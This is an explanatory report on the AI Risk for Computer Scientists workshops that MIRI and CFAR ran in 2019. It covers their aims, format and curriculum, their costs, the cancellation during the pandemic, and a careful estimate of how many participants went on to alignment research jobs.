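# The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in 2019

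## What the workshops were and why MIRI and CFAR ran them

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of free residential workshops for programmers and other technically skilled people who wanted to think about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, ran the series together from February 2018 to early 2020. They held eight workshops in 2019. Participants spent about half their time on reasoning techniques and half on AI alignment, the technical problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. MIRI hoped to hire some of the participants.

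### The two organisations

In 2019, MIRI was a mathematics and computer science research group with a research staff approaching 20 and a budget of around $6 million. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2019) described its goal as learning how to reliably aim future general-purpose AI systems at known targets. Its staff believed humanity still lacked some of the core concepts needed to do this, and they spent most of their effort looking for them. They published little of what they found.

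CFAR taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Its standard "mainline" workshop was not about AI. In a December progress report, CFAR (2019) said its real aim was to spread "a particular set of epistemic norms among a particular set of people", which was much narrower than making the general public more rational, the aim many people inferred from its name. By then CFAR had been giving roughly a third of its staff time to AIRCS for two years. CFAR and MIRI also shared people, including Anna Salamon, who was CFAR's president when the series began and sat on MIRI's board.

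### Why MIRI wanted engineers

Until about 2017 MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, was almost entirely mathematical. One of its central problems, "embedded agency", was how to describe a reasoning system that is part of its environment, is smaller than that environment and has to reason about itself. Few people were suited to this work, and the only way MIRI knew to speed it up was to find more mathematicians of an unusual kind.

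New lines of research changed that. Executive director Nate Soares outlined them in MIRI's *2018 update*, published that November. Staff were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. They wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start. They were also trying to work out which parts of cognition could be made easy to inspect, and running experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet tried on a computer. All of this required building software to test ideas, and Soares wrote that good engineers from many backgrounds could now use their time to advance the research.

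The purpose was still theoretical. Soares called it "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He did not expect the new optimisation methods to be able to classify pictures of cats soon. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a functional programming language in which programs are built from functions in the mathematical sense and a strict type system catches many errors before the program runs. Programmers who enjoy Haskell tend to enjoy abstraction too, which helps explain where MIRI looked for recruits.

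In a fundraising appeal in December 2017, almost a year before the public account of the research, MIRI set a goal of adding around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). It looked for programming ability and "value alignment", and offered to pay excellent candidates whatever salary they needed. The 2018 update set the technical standard at the level of a high-end Google programmer and did not require a doctorate, machine learning background or research experience. In May 2019, MIRI thought it would most likely make six to eight hires (*2018 in review*, 2019). By December it counted eight, with a ninth due to start in February.

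In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The first drawback Soares listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because fewer outsiders would get the chance to collaborate with its staff. He promised to offset some of that loss, and he went on to recommend AIRCS as one route into MIRI. The workshops let candidates who could not read the research spend several days with the people doing it.

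### Format and admission

The organisers gave the length of a workshop as four, four and a half or five days, probably depending on how they counted the days of arrival and departure. On the official web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI promised to cover all costs, including lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. Participants flew to the Bay Area, met at the Berkeley office and travelled together for two hours to Bodega Bay, on the coast to the north, where CFAR had a former bed-and-breakfast. Most shared bedrooms. Mornings and afternoons were filled with talks, classes, discussions and walks, with frequent breaks, and evenings were for games, a night hike or more conversation.

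Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, had applied to MIRI and attended at its invitation. In *AIRCS workshop*, he described 70-minute sessions with 20-minute breaks between them. The staff split the participants into halves, thirds or quarters and repeated each session for every group, so that people could talk with the teacher. They reshuffled the groups so that everyone met. Participants also had time to teach one another. One lectured on category theory and quantum circuits, as Arthur remembered it, and others wrote Haskell.

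Admission was selective, and the organisers' descriptions of it changed over time. In September 2018 MIRI described the workshops as invite-only and intended for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds. Two months later Soares invited readers to apply or nominate a friend, but wrote that the workshops were open only to people whom Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". He added, with some humour, that Shlegeris made this judgement arbitrarily. By the end of 2019 CFAR described a somewhat wider intake of mostly programmers, with some mathematicians, physicists and others with significant technical skill. Arthur knew of someone with a doctorate in economics who was invited, and at his own workshop he met a doctoral student working on AI safety as well as people new to the subject.

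MIRI drew participants largely from communities whose style of thinking it considered well suited to the problem, though it named only functional programming. Edward Kmett, a well-known and prolific Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, helped it recruit through his connections in that community. In a reply to Arthur's account, Kmett estimated that he had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked with the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew.

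### What the workshops taught

The alignment half of the curriculum covered forecasting, different researchers' views of where the technical problems lie, and possible lines of research. It included approaches from outside MIRI. CFAR's example was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), proposed by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Roughly, a person works with copies of an AI model to solve problems that neither could solve alone, developers train a new model to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

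In one talk that Arthur describes, Shlegeris presented a rough estimate of when computers might match biological intelligence. He multiplied the firing rate of neurons by the number of neurons in a brain and the number of living creatures, made a similar calculation for the world's processors, and compared the two. The result implied that a supercomputer could already simulate a human being. He asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Arthur answered that one would have to simulate the creatures' environments and interactions as well as their brains.

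The rationality half resembled CFAR's other courses. Arthur listed sessions on several techniques, including "inner sim" (asking one's gut how a plan is likely to turn out) and "focusing" (attending to a vague bodily sense of a problem until one can put it into words). Participants practised the techniques on a question about AI or a personal problem.

One of the techniques was double crux, a method for two people who disagree about a claim, A. They look for a second claim, B, which they also disagree about and which would change either person's mind about A if they changed their mind about B. CFAR explained the method with school uniforms. If A is that pupils should wear them, B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Once the two have found B, they agree on what would settle their disagreement. Ideally, B is concrete enough for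 them to check. If it isn't, they look for a further claim that would change their minds about B in the same way.

The pair first define their terms and choose a specific case. Each then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's. When they find a shared crux, they imagine it settled each way to test whether that would change their minds. CFAR admitted that it taught the search for cruxes less well than the other steps, because it had not fully worked out how people find them. It still thought the method was promising for hard subjects such as existential risk. Arthur argued with staff about the likelihood of human-level AI just after the double crux session, and came to think that much of their disagreement came from his greater pessimism about the future of scientific research. He was not sure whether the technique had helped.

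Circling is a looser exercise, and CFAR did not invent it. A group, often of four to twelve people, sits in a circle and talks about what it is like to be there together, including what they feel at that moment and how they are reacting to one another. A facilitator keeps time and takes part. Sometimes there is no set topic, and sometimes the group focuses on one member and tries to imagine that person's experience. CFAR came from the rationalist community, whose main online forum is LessWrong. *Circling*, an essay posted there, presents the exercise as training in introspection and in staying open to unwelcome information. The essay draws on its author's 400 or more hours of practice and cites no tests. It also warns that circling can leave people with false beliefs, and can do harm when a facilitator is not equipped to handle the psychological material that comes up. Many LessWrong users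 thought circling was admired more than the evidence justified.

Arthur's workshop had small circles on each of the first two days and one long circle for everybody on the third. He had heard that CFAR did not usually include circling in its mainline workshops. The organisers included it at AIRCS because they thought it helped people notice tacit knowledge, such as hunches and early research intuitions, in themselves and in others. They taught participants to distinguish this from explicit knowledge, which one can state and check piece by piece.

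### Neighbouring programmes

MIRI and CFAR also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which in 2019 took place at the same house from 9 to 24 August. The organisers explained how it differed from AIRCS when MIRI announced that year's programme. An earlier CFAR event, "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), is also easy to mistake for part of the series.

| | AIRCS | MSFP | CFAR for ML |
|---|---|---|---|
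| Length | Four to five days | About two weeks | A standard CFAR workshop plus one day |
| Frequency | About every two months | Once a year | Once, in September 2016 |
| Run by | MIRI and CFAR | MIRI and CFAR | CFAR |
| Emphasis | Computer science | Mathematics, especially embedded agency | Reasoning techniques, with a final day on alignment |

MSFP fellows spent several days working on open research questions with MIRI staff, and AIRCS workshops were too short for this. Soares recommended MSFP to mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations and AIRCS to computer scientists interested in the newer work.

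A commenter on Arthur's account wrote that he too had been through AIRCS and had left just as confused. An organiser replied that the commenter had attended "CFAR for ML", a 2016 workshop that CFAR ran without MIRI on a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). AIRCS had smaller groups, of about 15 people instead of 23, and spent a larger share of its time on AI risk. The commenter accepted the correction, so his complaint is not evidence about AIRCS, although the organiser granted that the commenter might have felt much the same at a recent workshop.

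### What the organisers wanted from them

MIRI emphasized recruitment when it described the workshops. It wrote in 2018 that they were very useful for getting to know potential staff, and in December 2019 that its hires and job trials typically came from them. It also counted AIRCS among its recruiting activities when it explained its 2018 spending. In its review of 2018, MIRI described a broader aim, saying that it wanted to cause good discussions, help participants decide whether and how to contribute, and in the process find out whether they might join MIRI or another alignment group.

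In December 2019, CFAR staff took questions from the public on LessWrong in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019). Salamon said there that the main purpose of AIRCS was to help people become more capable and less disoriented in thinking about AI risk, alongside researchers attempting the same thing. She objected to people describing it as outreach or as a way of changing careers, though she agreed that it had those effects.

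Salamon thought that coming to believe in a "singularity", a future that machine intelligence transforms beyond recognition, often disoriented people more than losing a deeply held childhood religion. Some became unsure whether they could still spend time or money on themselves when so much was at stake. Others could no longer enjoy an afternoon at the beach with friends, because the conversation seemed unrelated to what mattered, and others wondered whether ordinary moral rules still applied. She had seen each of these confusions several times, though not in most people, and thought they were all fixable errors of thinking. The workshops therefore included discussion of how to keep basic good sense when the stakes are enormous. Many participants came more than once, with months of ordinary life in between, which Salamon saw as gradual acculturation.

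She also called the workshops "sandboxes". In each, she tried to create a small, temporary culture where research could flourish and people could approach alignment while remaining "normal humans". She hoped that what she learned would eventually improve the culture at MIRI and other long-term teams.

CFAR's own progress report of the same month described AIRCS as designed to recruit and train programmers for alignment research, and primarily to benefit MIRI's programmes. That is closer to MIRI's account than to Salamon's, and it fits better with an admission rule based on MIRI's hiring standard. Salamon told Arthur, whom MIRI had turned down after his workshop, that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that", and that she hoped participants would go into various careers in AI safety.

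## How many workshops, where, at what cost, and how the series ended

### Number and attendance

MIRI reported eight AIRCS workshops in its review of 2018 and another eight for 2019 in its December 2019 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2019). One more in early 2020 brought the series to about 17 workshops in two years.

Organisers gave other figures in passing. Colm Ó Riain of MIRI wrote in 2019 that AIRCS took place about once every two months, or six times a year. Another organiser, in the discussion of Arthur's account, put it at roughly nine a year since February 2018. Sixteen workshops in the 23 months to the end of 2019 work out at a little over eight a year, so the higher estimate is close and Ó Riain's is low. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a chronology by outside observers Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, lists the first workshop in February 2018, then "seven more in 2018 and many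 more in 2019". MIRI's two counts show no growth in the series, though "many more" could suggest it.

In summer 2019, CFAR ran a standard AIRCS workshop and a new kind for alumni, where past participants could take the material "deeper and further", according to its August newsletter (CFAR, 2019). The newsletter did not include how many people came or what they studied. The alumni workshop fit Salamon's view of AIRCS as gradual acculturation. It was separate from an experimental weekend on double crux that CFAR held in January for a dozen of its workshop mentors, which it also called an alumni workshop.

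MIRI did not say whether its count of eight workshops for 2019 included the alumni workshop. If not, the total was nine.

Attendance is less certain than the number of workshops. The organiser who estimated nine workshops a year also estimated about 15 participants at each, while one participant put attendance at about 20. At those sizes, eight workshops would have had between 120 and 160 places. The number of different people was lower, since some came more than once, and neither organisation gave it in its year-end reports. Any success rate for the 2019 workshops therefore depends on a guess about how many people attended.

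### Location

The 2019 workshops were probably all at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. CFAR wrote in its May 2019 newsletter that the AIRCS workshops "take place at our Bodega Bay venue", and MIRI named the same house on the series' official page.

In its progress report, CFAR calculated that 23% of the workshop days it ran or helped to run in 2018 and 2019 were in Europe. It listed three mainline workshops, a mentorship training, part of its instructor training, a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and a 2018 summer programme for mathematically talented school students, but no AIRCS workshop. An AIRCS workshop could have taken place elsewhere in the United States, but CFAR mentioned none in its May or August newsletter.

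The earliest workshops of 2018 must have taken place somewhere else. CFAR announced in February 2018, the month of the first AIRCS workshop, that it had acquired the house, but according to Rice and Naik it expected to take possession only in June or July. CFAR's *Updates Archive* records that in August, after some months of renovation, CFAR told its readers the venue was "up and running". By the start of 2019 it had been in use for several months.

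### Staff time and money

Neither organisation published the price of an AIRCS workshop. CFAR's main contribution was labour, which it estimated at a third of its staff time. It based the estimate on the mix of workshops it ran, because most of its other work was preparation for them. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019. CFAR had kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant for three years, so AIRCS largely displaced other workshops.

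The clearest financial figure comes from a December 2019 overview, in which CFAR (2019) reported that, as of 1 December, it expected MIRI to reimburse it roughly $215,000 for AIRCS and MSFP. This figure cannot be used as the annual cost of AIRCS, because CFAR did not divide it between the two programmes and MIRI may have paid other bills earlier in the year. For comparison, CFAR spent about $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019 and expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the amount outstanding equalled slightly less than two months of its expected 2020 spending.

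CFAR's reported programme costs included only the expenses it would have avoided by not running the programmes, so they left out salaries and most of the venue's upkeep. If CFAR billed MIRI on the same basis, staff time was an additional cost. Salaries made up about a quarter of the $2.6 million CFAR spent in 2018, or around $650,000. A third of that, a little over $200,000, is only a rough guide to what CFAR's labour on AIRCS was worth in a year.

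The house cost much more. Buying and renovating it took about 40% of CFAR's 2018 spending, or roughly $1 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit funder, gave $800,000 for the down payment. But all of CFAR's programmes could use the house, and CFAR wrote that having its own venue made workshops cheaper and less time-consuming to run.

MIRI's accounts contain less about AIRCS. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, almost $1 million more than it had projected, and recruiting was the largest use of the extra money. Within its programme budget, about $170,000 of the increase went to internships and $54,000 to grants for people retraining in AI safety. Most of the rest went to AIRCS, but MIRI did not give the amount, and it gave no figure for the workshops in its December 2019 appeal either.

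### The plan for 2020 and the cancellation

As of December 2019, MIRI planned to run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020 and keep experimenting with new versions of them. It called the programme the best way it knew to set talented people on a path into AI research and engineering, and it hoped to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021. CFAR planned much the same mix of workshops as in the previous two years and intended to keep recruiting and training alignment researchers, especially for MIRI.

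Only one of the ten is known to have taken place. In CFAR's *December newsletter* of 2020, Elizabeth Garrett wrote that the year had started well, with a mainline workshop and an AIRCS workshop. At the beginning of March, CFAR cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to start in a week. Garrett said the main reason was to give people enough time to prepare for the coronavirus. The workshop due to start in a week was probably a mainline one, which CFAR had scheduled for 4 to 8 March as a kind of final exam for its trainee instructors.

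With its offices closed, CFAR gave its staff what it called a "workshop sabbatical" to study, work on outside projects and rest from workshops. In June, CFAR instructor Adam Scholl wrote in reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question *How is it going with CFAR?* that staff had already planned to spend a couple of months of the year this way. He said they were considering online workshops, mentoring by video call and helping other organisations, but had not decided.

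The sabbatical ended around September. By December CFAR was offering its alumni experimental coaching at $40 an hour, planning a school that would teach rationality in a way "more like studying botany", and testing an online workshop for staff of the note-taking company Roam. Garrett did not mention an online version of AIRCS or a date for the workshops' return.

### Burnout and funding

CFAR had been thinking about sabbaticals before the pandemic because its staff kept burning out. In December 2019 it reported that employees typically spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. Those who remained had little time to learn or to improve their work. As one remedy, CFAR was considering working in three-month sprints, with a month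 off for everyone between them.

A commenter on the report suggested hiring more operations staff. A former employee, who had left "fairly burnt" after three years, replied that in their experience the problem had little to do with operations capacity. CFAR was also short-staffed, with considerably fewer people than in 2017 and 2018. The AIRCS workshops added to a demanding schedule, but CFAR did not single them out as a cause of burnout, and said in the same report that it was excited about them.

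CFAR's funding was also uncertain. It had held no fundraiser in 2018, after a scandal over its handling of abuse allegations against a community member. In April 2019 it received $150,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which helped it avoid major cuts over the next few months, according to Rice and Naik. Its biggest continuing worry was funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that had given it about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019, more than a third of what CFAR expected to spend in 2020. Open Philanthropy decided to end this general support and recommended a partial exit grant of $375,000, which it made in February 2020.

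In December 2019 CFAR had enough money for about 12 months, counting grants it expected to receive. It generally aimed to have enough for 18. It said it was looking for new funders "to avoid major cutbacks to our budget and strategic plan". Its winter fundraiser brought in $225,552, above the basic target of $200,000 but below the stretch goal of $650,000.

MIRI also had a disappointing winter. Its fundraiser brought in $601,120 of a $1 million goal, compared with $947,000 the year before and $2.5 million in 2017, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. MIRI's possible explanations included lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law, fewer matching offers and the chance absence of very large gifts, though it could not say how much each mattered. Several donors had told MIRI that its policy of keeping research private was a problem for them, either because they disagreed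 with it or because they felt they had too little published work to judge MIRI by.

Despite the shortfall, MIRI expected to carry out most of its planned growth. It still had reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years, slightly less than the 1.25 to 1.5 years it would have had after a successful campaign. By December 2020 it had since received grants of $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

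Lack of money is therefore a weak explanation for why MIRI did not return to AIRCS. It is a more plausible explanation for CFAR, which lost its general support from Open Philanthropy in the same year that MIRI received millions from it. But CFAR knew about that decision when it planned its 2020 workshops, and still held the first AIRCS of the year. CFAR mentioned neither funding nor burnout when it explained the March cancellation.

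### Why the workshops did not resume

By the end of 2020, MIRI had lost confidence in the research it had wanted the engineers for. A year earlier, Soares had reported steady progress on the lines of work begun in 2017, but he was already disappointed by the lack of exciting results. In December 2020, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the search for an alternative foundation to gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

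Slow progress was part of the reason. Soares thought that alignment researchers had to succeed before artificial general intelligence arrived, and that a project moving too slowly was worth abandoning for one with a better chance. MIRI had no replacement ready, and its leaders were pessimistic about most of the approaches other groups were pursuing.

Some staff who had worked on the 2017 projects were leaving because the new direction suited them less well. Others were trying to rescue the projects or moving to different experiments. MIRI was considering several futures, including becoming a home for a range of research approaches. It did not mention AIRCS or repeat the target it had set a year before of ten more research staff.

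MIRI was also thinking of leaving Berkeley. It had moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March 2020, and many researchers found that they worked better when they lived together in quiet places. Staff had long noticed that they had unusually good conversations at small research retreats, and MIRI now wanted a workplace where such conversations could happen every day. These plans were for existing staff. Scholl wrote in October that CFAR mostly felt the same way about moving, although it had not discussed the details.

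The pandemic interrupted the series, and by the time in-person events were possible again, MIRI had much less need for the programmers that AIRCS was meant to find. The change in research may explain why MIRI did not revive the workshops, but this is an inference, since MIRI did not make the connection. The change cannot explain the cancellation itself, because MIRI announced it in December, nine months after the workshops were cancelled.

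Recruitment had slowed by then but had not stopped. MIRI's *July 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced that Blake Jones, an experienced systems programmer who had begun a study fellowship there in late 2019, before the pandemic, was joining the research team full-time. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* describes a new applicant's experience. The applicant applied to be a software engineer on 26 February and took a multiple-choice programming test on 2 March. According to the applicant, MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. This is one person's account, but it suggests that MIRI had paused at least some outside recruitment for the same reason that CFAR cancelled its workshops.

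By July 2022 CFAR was again taking applications for in-person workshops, to be held in Prague that autumn. But MIRI wrote on the official AIRCS page that as of 2023 it was not actively planning any more AIRCS workshops, though it might run some in future. It dated the most recent ones to late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and gave no reason for the continued pause. The rest of the page still described the series in the present tense and invited people to apply.

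By January 2024, MIRI had become even more pessimistic. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. AIRCS had been built on the hope that more good researchers and engineers could speed up that progress.

MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until 2025. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that it raised about $1.8 million in direct donations, or $3.4 million with matching funds, towards a goal of $6 million. Further gifts helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves, and MIRI said it could be much more confident about hiring. It also said its strategy had changed significantly since 2019.

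CFAR returned to its older work. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists it as active on a reduced scale, with workshops resuming in 2025 after a break. In an undated invitation to a trial workshop at a summer camp, a CFAR team offered the basics of its classic curriculum and a chance to help develop a new one. The team wanted rationality exercises to respect people as "organic wholes" and said it would design new workshops over the following year or so.

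## How many participants went on to jobs in alignment research

By the end of 2019, CFAR knew of 12 people who had attended at least one AIRCS workshop and had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. It thought the workshops had contributed to nine of those moves. MIRI had hired six attendees. All of these figures come from the organisers, who did not publish names with them.

### The organisers' counts

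MIRI published one count in 2019 and CFAR published two. Each covered something slightly different.

| Published | People covered | Outcomes | Credit given to AIRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, MIRI | Participants in the 2018 workshops | One full-time job at MIRI, four internships there, about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year, and several jobs at other safety organisations | No estimate |
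| August 2019, CFAR | All alumni since February 2018 | Eight new full-time jobs in AI safety, plus several internships | Roughly half of the eight said AIRCS played a substantial role |
| December 2019, CFAR | All graduates so far | 12 jobs or internships in technical safety research | A "non-trivial causal role" in nine, in CFAR's judgement |

The August and December counts used different criteria, so the rise from eight to 12 does not mean that four more people changed careers that autumn. The August count left out internships. Adding the "several" internships to the eight jobs gives around 11 or more, so the total may hardly have changed by December. However, the December count included only technical research, while the August count included any full-time job in AI safety.

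The share of moves credited to the workshops rose from about half in August to three quarters in December, but the December standard was looser. In August, alumni reported whether AIRCS had played a substantial role. In December, CFAR made the judgement and counted any role that was more than trivial. Someone who was already leaning towards alignment research and got a small push from a workshop could count in December but not in August. The August figure, about four people, is the better guide to how many careers the workshops changed substantially.

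Three of the 12 had left their positions by December and were not working as alignment researchers. Two had been interns, and the third had held a full-time job. CFAR expected that some of them might return to similar work. The nine who remained were not necessarily the nine whose moves CFAR credited to AIRCS.

The graduates who did not go to MIRI had taken positions at FHI, on OpenAI's alignment team and at Ought, a nonprofit that studied using machine learning to help people reason. CFAR did not say how many went to each. If the 12 include all six of MIRI's hires, at most six people went elsewhere, and fewer if any of the other six positions were MIRI internships.

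### MIRI's growth

MIRI's research team added Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett in 2018. By December 2019, MIRI was "up eight research staff" in two years, compared with a target of about ten. A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

Between May and December, MIRI's count of new research staff rose from three to eight, and the number of AIRCS graduates it was known to have hired rose from one to CFAR's figure of six. These counts don't establish that AIRCS supplied three quarters of the new staff, though the matching increases seem to support it. MIRI also said that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops.

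But the two figures may count different people. CFAR did not say that all six graduates had joined the research staff, or that all of them were still at MIRI. "Up eight" may also be a net figure, after departures. If MIRI had hired ten researchers and lost two, it would also have been up eight, but six graduates would have made up 60% of its hires instead of 75%. It is also unclear whether CFAR would have counted Kmett as a graduate, because he attended many workshops largely to help. The safest conclusion is that AIRCS was MIRI's main source of new researchers in 2019, though the exact share is unknown.

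In May, MIRI thought about ten people from the 2018 workshops were likely to join within a year. If the five additional hires came from that group, about half had joined after seven months, which is roughly in line with the forecast. But some may have come from the 2019 workshops instead.

### A rough success rate

Neither organisation published a success rate, but the number of places allows an estimate. The 16 workshops of 2018 and 2019 had 240 places if each took 15 people, or 320 if each took 20. Twelve outcomes are 5% of places at the smaller size and 3.75% at the larger. Counting only the nine moves to which CFAR thought AIRCS had contributed lowers these rates to 3.75% and 2.8%.

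These are rates per place, and the rate per person must be higher because some people came more than once. If, for example, a quarter of the 240 places went to returning participants, then 180 different people would have attended, and 12 would be 6.7% of them. The organisers did not publish the real proportion of returning participants.

Participants who attended in November 2019 had only a few weeks to find a job before CFAR published its count in December. Students had to finish their degrees, and other participants had jobs to leave. CFAR wrote that similar earlier programmes had often had effects a couple of years later, and it expected more AIRCS alumni to enter the field. The 2018 figures allow a partial check, because those participants had had at least four months by the time MIRI reported on them. MIRI hired one and took four as interns, roughly 4% of about 120 places, and this figure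 excludes other employers.

AIRCS did not promise participants a job, and Salamon did not consider changing careers its main purpose, so a rate of around 5% is less disappointing than it would be for a training course that promised jobs. But the organisers had chosen people whose technical ability was close to what MIRI looked for in its own staff, so the rate is little evidence of what a similar workshop would do for programmers in general.

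### Whether the workshops caused the moves

It is unclear how many of the 12 would have gone into alignment research anyway. Estimating this would require a comparison group about as skilled and interested as those who attended, such as people whom the organisers admitted but who could not come. Neither organisation published figures for such a group. CFAR based its count of nine on its own judgement, and it had an interest in the answer because it co-organised the workshops and was raising money at the time.

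Selection makes it harder to tell whether the workshops led to these jobs. Some participants, including Arthur, had already applied to MIRI before they attended, so the workshop might not have changed their plans even if MIRI later hired them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a later essay on career programmes in the field, makes this argument about a research fellowship. In the fellowship's own report, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the essay points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research on their own. Staff can therefore mistake the results of selecting people well for the effect of the programme.

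In its impact report, CFAR (2017) tried to identify participants whose expected impact on the world had increased. It found an increase for 32% of those who were already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before they came, and for 14% of the others. People who were already involved may have been more ready to act on what they learned, or they may have been on course to have more impact before the workshop. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, and they describe CFAR's programmes before AIRCS existed.

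MIRI's hires are also hard to interpret because MIRI used the workshops as a stage in its hiring. A graduate who joined MIRI might have learned about alignment at the workshop and decided to work on it. Or the graduate might already have wanted the job and spent four days at Bodega Bay so that MIRI's staff could decide whether to offer it. Both cases would pass CFAR's test of a non-trivial role, since the workshop, like a job interview, would have contributed to the hire. CFAR listed MIRI's greater familiarity with candidates as a separate benefit, which it hoped would improve the average quality of hires. MIRI can benefit in this way even when the workshop doesn't bring anyone new into the field.

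The backgrounds of the people MIRI hired make the second possibility plausible. In December 2019, MIRI named four recent or upcoming hires but did not say which of them had attended AIRCS. Evan Hubinger had been a research intern at MIRI and OpenAI and had co-written a paper on alignment with a MIRI researcher. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Rafe Kennedy had been doing independent research on existential risk. Nix was about to graduate in mathematics and had done some research on deep reinforcement learning. All four had earlier experience related to AI or existential risk, although the workshops could still have influenced when they moved or which organisation they chose.

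MIRI and CFAR also brought people in through other, overlapping routes. In 2018 MIRI hosted nine research interns, made grants to two people who were retraining in AI safety, and ran a summer fellows programme with CFAR, which the summer interns attended. The fellows programme had more than 170 applicants for 30 places. A person could go through two or three of these routes before joining MIRI, and it would then be reasonable to credit each of them with contributing.

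Some of the evidence is more favourable to AIRCS. The people who went to FHI, Ought and OpenAI are a better test of the workshops' effect than MIRI's own hires, because AIRCS was not a stage in those organisations' recruitment. About four alumni said the workshops had played a substantial role in their moves, and they knew more about their own plans than CFAR did. CFAR also did not credit the workshops for three of the 12.

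MIRI had set out to hire about ten researchers, had fallen slightly short and wanted about ten more, so an additional suitable person would probably have enlarged the team without displacing anyone. This gives less force to another common objection to career programmes, that they add little when a good outside candidate could have filled the same vacancy.

CFAR wrote that even in the clearest cases "it's hard to confidently estimate counterfactuals", because neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if they had never met. It had a similar problem estimating the effect of its programmes as a whole. Of 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, CFAR found that 38 had attended one of its workshops. It thought workshops had played a non-trivial role in at least 15 of those 38 careers,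 or about 40%, compared with 75% for AIRCS. The 38 could include people who were already researchers when they attended, while the AIRCS figure covers only people who took a position afterwards, so the gap does not show that AIRCS was more effective.

### The half that CFAR did not count

The progress report also included a guess that, across all of CFAR's programmes, effects other than career changes made up "something like half of CFAR's total impact". These included better reasoning about existential risk, an education in alignment research that was hard to get elsewhere, and friendships and working relationships that CFAR would never hear about. The report described the evidence for this guess as less legible.

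It is reasonable to expect that the workshops also affected participants who did not take jobs in alignment research. A programmer who stays in an ordinary job may still give money, advise a friend or change careers five years later. Nobody measured these effects, so they cannot be counted in an estimate of what AIRCS achieved, but it would be just as hard to show that they were small.

CFAR also told donors that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought MIRI's work had low value should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. A year later, MIRI judged that the research it had wanted engineers for had largely failed, which weakened the case for counting each hire as progress on alignment.

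### What funders concluded

None of CFAR's funders in this period published an assessment of AIRCS based on outcomes.

Oliver Habryka investigated CFAR for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement. He wrote in the fund's April 2019 grant recommendations that he was "quite positive" about the programmer workshops. He liked the chance to develop a curriculum focused almost entirely on forming accurate beliefs rather than on personal productivity. He expected MIRI to pay for the workshops whether or not the fund gave CFAR money, though the workshops still needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors. He did not mention how many participants had found jobs.

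Habryka was less confident about CFAR itself, though he still recommended the grant. All of its founding staff and many other early employees had left, the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops he valued most, and he thought CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. He also disclosed that he worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee, because it provided operational support to LessWrong, which he helped run.

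Open Philanthropy set the clearest test when it gave CFAR $1 million over two years in January 2018, just before the first AIRCS workshop. The grant notice, *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018), stated that Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes improved career trajectories. Open Philanthropy's notice of its 2020 exit grant gave no reason for leaving and did not mention AIRCS, and CFAR staff reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy may have left because it found the evidence inadequate, but the decision could have had as much to do with CFAR's other workshops or its management.

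Other funders continued to give to CFAR. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted it $110,000 in August 2019 and $150,000 in November. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended a second $150,000 in August, but a private donor paid it instead. All of this money was for CFAR as an organisation, so it shows continued confidence in CFAR but is little evidence about AIRCS.

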